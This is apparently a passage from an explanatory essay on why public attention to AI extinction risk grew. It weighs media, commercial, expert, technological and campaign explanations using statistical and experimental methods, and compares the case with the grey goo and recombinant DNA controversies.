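|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media amplification | Heavy coverage or sharing, then searches and worry | Anyone quotable, expert or not | Attention drops when editors turn to other news, even if warnings continue | Warnings that other news pushed aside lead to as many searches and speeches as the rest |
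| Commercial hype | A need for investment or a fight over regulation | Executives who profit if their models seem powerful | Companies short of money warn more | Warnings do nothing for investment or sales, or private documents show that executives expected them to hurt |
| Expert alarm | Findings that worry researchers, then warnings | People with relevant knowledge, including some who lose by speaking | Warnings continue when funding stops, and fade if researchers solve the safety problems | Warnings multiply while researchers' private worry stays flat |
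| Rapid change | An advance or incident that surprises the public | A widening circle of non-specialists | Attention fades once AI stops surprising people | Visible advances keep passing without a rise in attention |
| Campaigning | Grants, staff and advertising | Groups using messages they have tested | Attention drops where the spending stops | Places with heavy advertising show no more attention than similar places without it |

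Some of the evidence listed in the last column already exists. Researchers' private worry barely changed between 2022 and 2023, while public warnings multiplied. This counts against the simplest version of the expert alarm explanation, that experts speak up because they have become more worried.

A slump in AI investment would be an unusually good test of whether commercial hype explains the warnings. Companies would need money badly, while most academics would have the same reasons to speak as before. The test would be less reliable for campaign groups, because some of their donors' wealth is in AI shares. People who favor the hype explanation should predict beforehand whether a slump would bring more warnings or fewer, since either could look like confirmation afterwards.

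### Why a simple regression fails

A researcher might try to settle the matter by putting everything into one equation. For each week t, it could read:

A(t) = b₀ + b₁P(t) + b₂W(t) + b₃C(t) + b₄S(t) + e(t)

A is attention in a given week, for instance the number of online searches about AI extinction. P is the number of notable AI advances that week, W the number of public warnings, C the number of news articles about extinction, and S the amount campaign groups spent. Everything else that affects searches, such as films and elections, goes into e. b₀ is the number of searches in a week when P, W, C and S are all zero, and the other b's are weights. For example, b₃ is the number of extra searches that go with one more article when advances, warnings and spending stay the same. Regression finds the weights that best fit past data. To test the commercial hype explanation, the researcher would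 split W into warnings by people who could profit and warnings by everyone else.

Model releases, expert warnings and news articles affect one another, which makes their effects on public attention hard to separate. In a hypothetical example, each release prompts two warnings, each warning prompts ten articles, and each article prompts 1,000 searches. Releases and warnings have no other effect on searches, so one release produces 2 × 10 × 1,000 = 20,000 searches. Warnings and articles also sometimes appear for unrelated reasons, so a statistical analysis can separate the effects of all three.

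If the equation includes articles, warnings and releases, articles get a weight of 1,000 and the other two get zero, because neither makes a difference once the number of articles is fixed. If the researcher leaves out articles, warnings get a weight of 10,000 and releases still get zero. If the researcher leaves out warnings too, releases get 20,000. The same data can therefore make the media, the experts or the technology look like the sole cause, depending on which variables the researcher includes.

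All three results are correct answers to different questions. The first equation estimates the effect of one more article, and the last estimates the effect of one more release. The first equation is not proof that the technology is irrelevant.

C and S increase attention, but attention also increases C and S, because editors run more stories on subjects that readers are already looking up and donors give to causes in the news. A hidden cause could also affect both coverage and attention. For example, anger about data centres may have increased both the coverage of AI and the number of searches in 2026. If nobody measures that anger, the regression will overstate how many searches the articles caused.

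Collecting more data would not help much, because weekly figures from 2014 to 2026 would provide more than 600 data points but cover only three large waves of attention.

### Lagged models and event studies

Since causes come before effects, a researcher can test whether last week's warnings and articles help predict this week's searches. The economist Clive Granger proposed this kind of test in 1969. Warnings "Granger-cause" searches if adding past warnings to a forecast based on past searches makes it more accurate. The test is good at exposing false claims about which came first. If articles about extinction regularly appeared only after searches had risen, it would be hard to argue that the articles started the rise.

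One event can precede another without causing it. A model release might prompt a warning within a week and public curiosity within three weeks, even if nobody read the warning. A lagged statistical model would then show the warning as a cause of the curiosity. Timing can also mislead when people act in anticipation. Because Coxon gave an interview in advance, The Wall Street Journal's story appeared minutes before his first post. The two would coincide in daily data, but in data by the minute the coverage would seem to have caused the warning.

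An event study compares attention before and after a single event. Suppose searches average 20,000 a day for a month, a researcher resigns, and searches run at 80,000 a day for the next five days before returning to normal. The resignation seems to have added 60,000 × 5 = 300,000 searches. This estimate is reasonable if nobody expected the resignation and nothing else happened at the same time. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, 2018) lists before-and-after studies of "surprise" media events among the ways researchers try to make up for being unable to randomise the news.

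September 2026 fits those conditions badly, because Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist had both given warnings shortly before Coxon posted his. An event study could estimate how much attention the three warnings drew together, but not how much each one drew. Studies of famous events also overstate the effect of a typical warning, because the events became famous by drawing attention. A fair study would start from a list of all the resignations and open letters, including those that hardly anyone noticed.

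### When other news gets in the way

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. The same day, a student wounded six classmates at a school in suburban Atlanta. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

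Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, used this kind of accident to study whether television news coverage affects American disaster relief. They gathered data on 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. Disasters that made the television news were 29 percentage points more likely to get American relief, but severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so the gap could exist even if coverage had no effect.

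They therefore looked for something that affects coverage but is unrelated to how bad a disaster is. One measure was whether the Olympics were on. Another was "news pressure", the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories. News pressure was very high on the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson, for example, and the verdict had no effect on how deadly foreign earthquakes were. When the top three stories took an extra 2.4 minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about four percentage points and its chance of relief by about three.

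Dividing three by four suggests that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points among disasters whose coverage depended on what else was in the news. The fuller calculation gave 68 points, with a margin of error of about 49, so the effect was probably real but may have been much smaller. Averaged over all disasters, the effect was unlikely to be more than 16 points, because many would have received relief, or gone without it, regardless of coverage.

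Researchers could test whether media coverage draws attention to AI existential risk by listing warnings, recording how crowded the news was with other subjects when each appeared, and counting related searches and speeches over the following weeks. If warnings that came out during a war or a royal funeral got less coverage and then less political attention, coverage would have to be part of the reason warnings draw attention.

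One difficulty is that a campaign group, unlike a storm, can time a letter to avoid election day, so the researcher would have to use only big stories that broke after the letter's date was fixed. Another is that a huge story can distract people directly, and someone watching the Olympics may search less for everything. Eisensee and Strömberg faced a similar problem with distracted officials. They dropped the third of their cases that coincided with the busiest news, and found effects of similar size or larger in the rest.

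The third difficulty is sample size. If busy news lowered a warning's chance of coverage from 10% to 6%, the researcher would need about 700 warnings in busy periods and 700 in quiet ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To reach that total, they would have to include a lot of obscure papers and posts. Even then, the result would apply only to borderline stories, which other news can displace, so the method could reveal a lot about ordinary warnings but very little about the largest wave. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to get relief whatever else was on television, and by its second day Coxon's resignation was probably too big a story for other news to displace.

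### Experiments on the news and on its readers

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) randomised when news stories ran. They spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to take part in trials or the main experiment. In each round, two to five outlets prepared stories on one subject, such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and chose at random which week the stories would run. Over a week, the stories produced extra Twitter posts about the broad policy area equal to 62.7% of a normal day's total, or about 9% of a normal week's, which is a lot for a few small outlets.

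The experiment's eleven policy areas did not include AI, but the same design could be used to study it. If the same outlets ran stories about AI extinction in randomly chosen weeks, any consistent difference in posts between those weeks and others would be an effect of coverage. The experiment could not explain why editors normally choose such stories. It also excluded breaking news, which is how most people heard about Coxon.

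Comparing states is an easier way to estimate the effect of campaign spending, because the Future of Life Institute started its Protect What's Human campaign in only five. If, for example, searches about AI extinction then rose by 30% in those states and by 25% in similar states, the campaign would account for about five percentage points of the rise, provided that searches would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. They might not have, because all five states had Senate races in 2026, and candidates were talking about AI anyway.

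Experiments on readers can separate influences that usually occur together. When an executive warns of extinction, the audience gets a famous speaker, a possible profit motive and a frightening message at once. A factorial experiment varies each of these independently. One version might use four messengers (an executive, an academic, a former employee and a politician), three incentives (the speaker gains money by speaking, loses money, or neither) and three messages (AI could cause extinction, AI could take jobs, or AI is extremely powerful), for a total of 36 combinations. With 3,600 participants, only 100 would see each combination, but 900 would see each messenger and 1,200 would see each incentive and each message, so the experiment could estimate the average effect of each factor fairly precisely.

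Comparing a warning of extinction with a plain claim that a company's AI is powerful would test the commercial hype explanation. If the warning makes people keener to invest in the company, the threat adds something to the advertisement. If the plain claim works just as well, executives don't need to mention extinction to attract investors. If expert alarm explains the attention, the messenger should matter a great deal, and people should be more convinced by someone who loses money by speaking out. If media amplification explains it, people should share the extinction message more than other messages, whoever delivers it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments varied only the message, so they can't test these predictions. A factorial experiment that also varied the messenger could, but it would show only how audiences react, not why executives speak.

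### Company documents and forfeited shares

The best evidence about executives' motives is probably what they wrote without expecting the public to read it. American courts can force the parties in a lawsuit to hand over relevant emails and memos. Such papers have damaged tobacco companies. The line "Doubt is our product", for example, appears in a 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that later became public.

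An equivalent memo at an AI company, such as one advising the chief executive to mention extinction before a funding round, would come close to proving the marketing claim for that company. Emails in which executives worried that a warning would scare off customers would be strong evidence against it. The nonprofits that sued several AI companies in November 2026 may obtain such documents if their case gets that far.

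Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already produced a little evidence. It made public a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that stopping it was almost certainly impossible. Altman wrote this privately, before OpenAI existed, which suggests that his public concern was not invented to sell OpenAI's products. But Musk was a future donor, so Altman had reason to please him even in private. A lack of incriminating memos would be weak evidence of innocence, because careful people avoid writing such things down.

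Without documents, listeners have to judge motives from behaviour, such as giving up shares in order to speak. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of sincere insiders would give up valuable shares to speak, but only 3% of those who were marketing would. The sacrifice is then ten times as likely if the warning is sincere. A listener who first thought sincerity and marketing equally likely would now put the odds of sincerity at 10 to 1, or 91%. A more suspicious listener who began at 20%, or 1 to 4, would move to 10 to 4, or 71%.

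Coxon's sacrifice is weaker evidence than that, because he kept his shares in OpenAI and may go on to a career in commentary. If 10% of insiders with a selfish motive would have done the same, the ratio falls from ten to three. The two listeners then end at 75% and 43%, so the suspicious one would still think marketing more likely than not.

An insider's decision to give up shares is almost no evidence about amplification, because sincere and insincere warnings can both be amplified. Suppose the listener also thinks there is an 80% chance that editors and platforms made the audience far larger. The insider gives up the shares before anyone knows how far the post will spread, so the sacrifice is about equally likely with or without amplification. The estimate should therefore stay near 80%, though it might rise slightly because reporters like stories about sacrifice. The listener would learn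 more from comparing how editors and platforms treated similar warnings.

### Grey goo

Other technologies have also inspired warnings of catastrophe, so researchers can check whether the supposed causes of attention work elsewhere. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". The worst fear about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, was that tiny robots that copied themselves might escape and consume all living matter, leaving only "grey goo". That fear came from a 1986 book by Eric Drexler.

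The grey goo story had a famous technologist behind it, soon joined by Prince Charles and a Michael Crichton thriller. *The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press* (Anderson, Allan and colleagues, 2005) found that the prince's intervention in April 2003 was the main catalyst for much of the British coverage over the next fifteen months. *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, by ETC Group, a campaign group critical of the technology, describes front-page headlines about grey goo in tabloids around the world.

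The better newspapers were less excited. Friedman and Egolf (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*, found only 367 articles about nanotechnology's risks to health or the environment in 29 American and British newspapers and two news agencies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 105 discussed runaway technology, most of them published before 2005. The prince's comments in April 2003 and the responses to them produced a cluster of six articles. But the study left out British tabloids, so it would have missed many of the headlines ETC Group had in mind.

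Those 105 articles were about 1.7% of the more than 6,200 in the same newspapers that mentioned nanotechnology. In Allaham and colleagues' sample of AI news from 2022 to 2024, existential risk appeared in 2.8% of articles. The comparison is rough because the two searches differed in many ways, but it suggests that journalists writing about nanotechnology were nearly as likely to mention catastrophe as those writing about AI. The risk of extinction from AI may have received far more coverage mainly because there was more news about AI overall.

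Grey goo appeared in 41% of British newspaper articles about the risks of nanotechnology and 9% of American ones, although the science was the same in both countries. Prince Charles's involvement is an obvious reason. Friedman and Egolf also suggest that mad cow disease and genetically modified food had made British newspapers more concerned about safety.

Attention to nanotechnology's risks outlasted the fear of grey goo. American news stories about the risks rose from 36 in 2005 to 57 in 2006, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* (2007), but by then they were mostly about matters such as particles in sunscreen. Real harm did not guarantee coverage. In August 2009, news reports said that two Chinese workers had died and five had become seriously ill after working with nanoparticles in a paint factory. None of the American newspapers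 in Friedman and Egolf's study mentioned it.

This history fits poorly with two of the explanations. If editors amplified any sufficiently frightening story, grey goo should have received much more coverage. And if talk of doom helped sell powerful technologies, nanotechnology companies could have used it. ETC Group reports that the industry instead feared a repeat of the fight over genetically modified food, though a campaign group is not the best source on what companies were thinking.

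### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had postponed such an experiment, asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest work. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a Californian conference centre where AI researchers would later hold a similar debate, and agreed to resume the work under safety rules.

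The organizers of the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA invited sixteen journalists on condition that they publish nothing until it ended. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health in those years, remembers their reports as generally respectful. Time's *Doomsday*, written while the controversy was still going on, describes newspapers that "erupted with scare headlines". Both may be right, since Fredrickson was writing about the reporters who attended and Time about the press as a whole, but neither counted articles.

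The dispute over recombinant DNA research peaked in 1976 and 1977, more than a year after the Asilomar meeting. *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the research in the summer of 1976, to the dismay of biologists at Harvard and MIT. Congress considered legislation from mid-1976 to mid-1978 but passed none, according to NDSU's *The Recombinant DNA Debate*. Protesters at a scientific forum in Washington chanted "We shall not be cloned".

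Hardly any of this served an industry, since the biologists lived mainly on public grants and Genentech, the first major company in the field, opened only in 1976. Fear of a new technology can therefore reach newspapers, city halls and Congress without companies that profit from it. The scientists did have an interest in regulating themselves before others did, but if that was their plan, it went badly. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* reports that Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time. In a letter to a senator that year, which Distillations also quotes, he called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous".

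The postnormal account fits this case well. The experiments the scientists had suspended included those that could have settled how dangerous the work was. Residents joined the argument when the decision concerned laboratories in their own city. In 1977, specialists at a conference in Falmouth concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous. The rules were relaxed from the end of 1978 and the quarrel subsided, although the science kept advancing and investors were becoming more interested. If AI researchers ever reach a similar agreement, the public response will be a good test. If attention persisted, that would suggest that campaigners, companies or the media were keeping it going.

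Technical advances poorly explain the timing of the argument over genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) compares the United States with West Germany, where the argument peaked in the 1980s. Germans connected genetic engineering with Nazi eugenics, and the feminist, ecology and anti-nuclear movements took up the issue. In both countries the fear was older than the technique. Prominent biologists had been promoting human cloning and selective breeding since around 1960, and the public confused these ideas with the new laboratory work. Shortly before Asilomar, a man in Wisconsin wrote to ask Berg whether laboratories might produce human life by 1980, and Berg replied that such matters were not on the agenda.

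| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | Nanotechnology, 2000–04 | AI, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from people doing the work | Many, and they suspended some of it | Few | Many |
| Companies that might profit from alarm | Hardly any | Some, but they reportedly feared it | Several, and some of their executives warned |
| Campaign groups | Small | Small | Large and well funded |
| Something the public could try | No | Nothing like a tiny robot | Chatbots |
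| Experts' views of the worst danger | Divided, then mostly reassured | Mostly sceptical | Deeply divided |
| Attention | Peak in 1976–77, then a decline | Modest, with more in Britain | Repeated waves, highest in 2026 |

Three cases cannot show how much each factor in this table matters, but they can refute claims that a factor is always necessary or always enough. The recombinant DNA case suggests that such alarm does not require an industry that profits from it. The nanotechnology case suggests that a famous insider and a terrifying story are not enough to cause it. Unlike grey goo, AI and recombinant DNA have both had a large group of people who did the work, said publicly that it might be dangerous and disagreed about how dangerous it was.

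Country comparisons could help with AI too, because ChatGPT reached most of the world at about the same time. A researcher could look for countries where many people use chatbots but no frontier lab raises money and no campaign group has a large budget. If people there paid as much attention to the risk of extinction from AI as people elsewhere, neither local money nor local companies could be the reason. The main obstacle is that news crosses borders. Coxon's posts reached Britain within hours, and American campaigns also affect people abroad who read American news.

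The choice of comparison cases can also mislead. People who worry about AI singled out Asilomar long ago. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, introduced a 67-page study of whether Asilomar was a successful precedent. Asilomar and grey goo are also the scares that people remember. A fairer sample would start with every technology that a scientific academy had warned about, including the many for which the warning never reached a newspaper.
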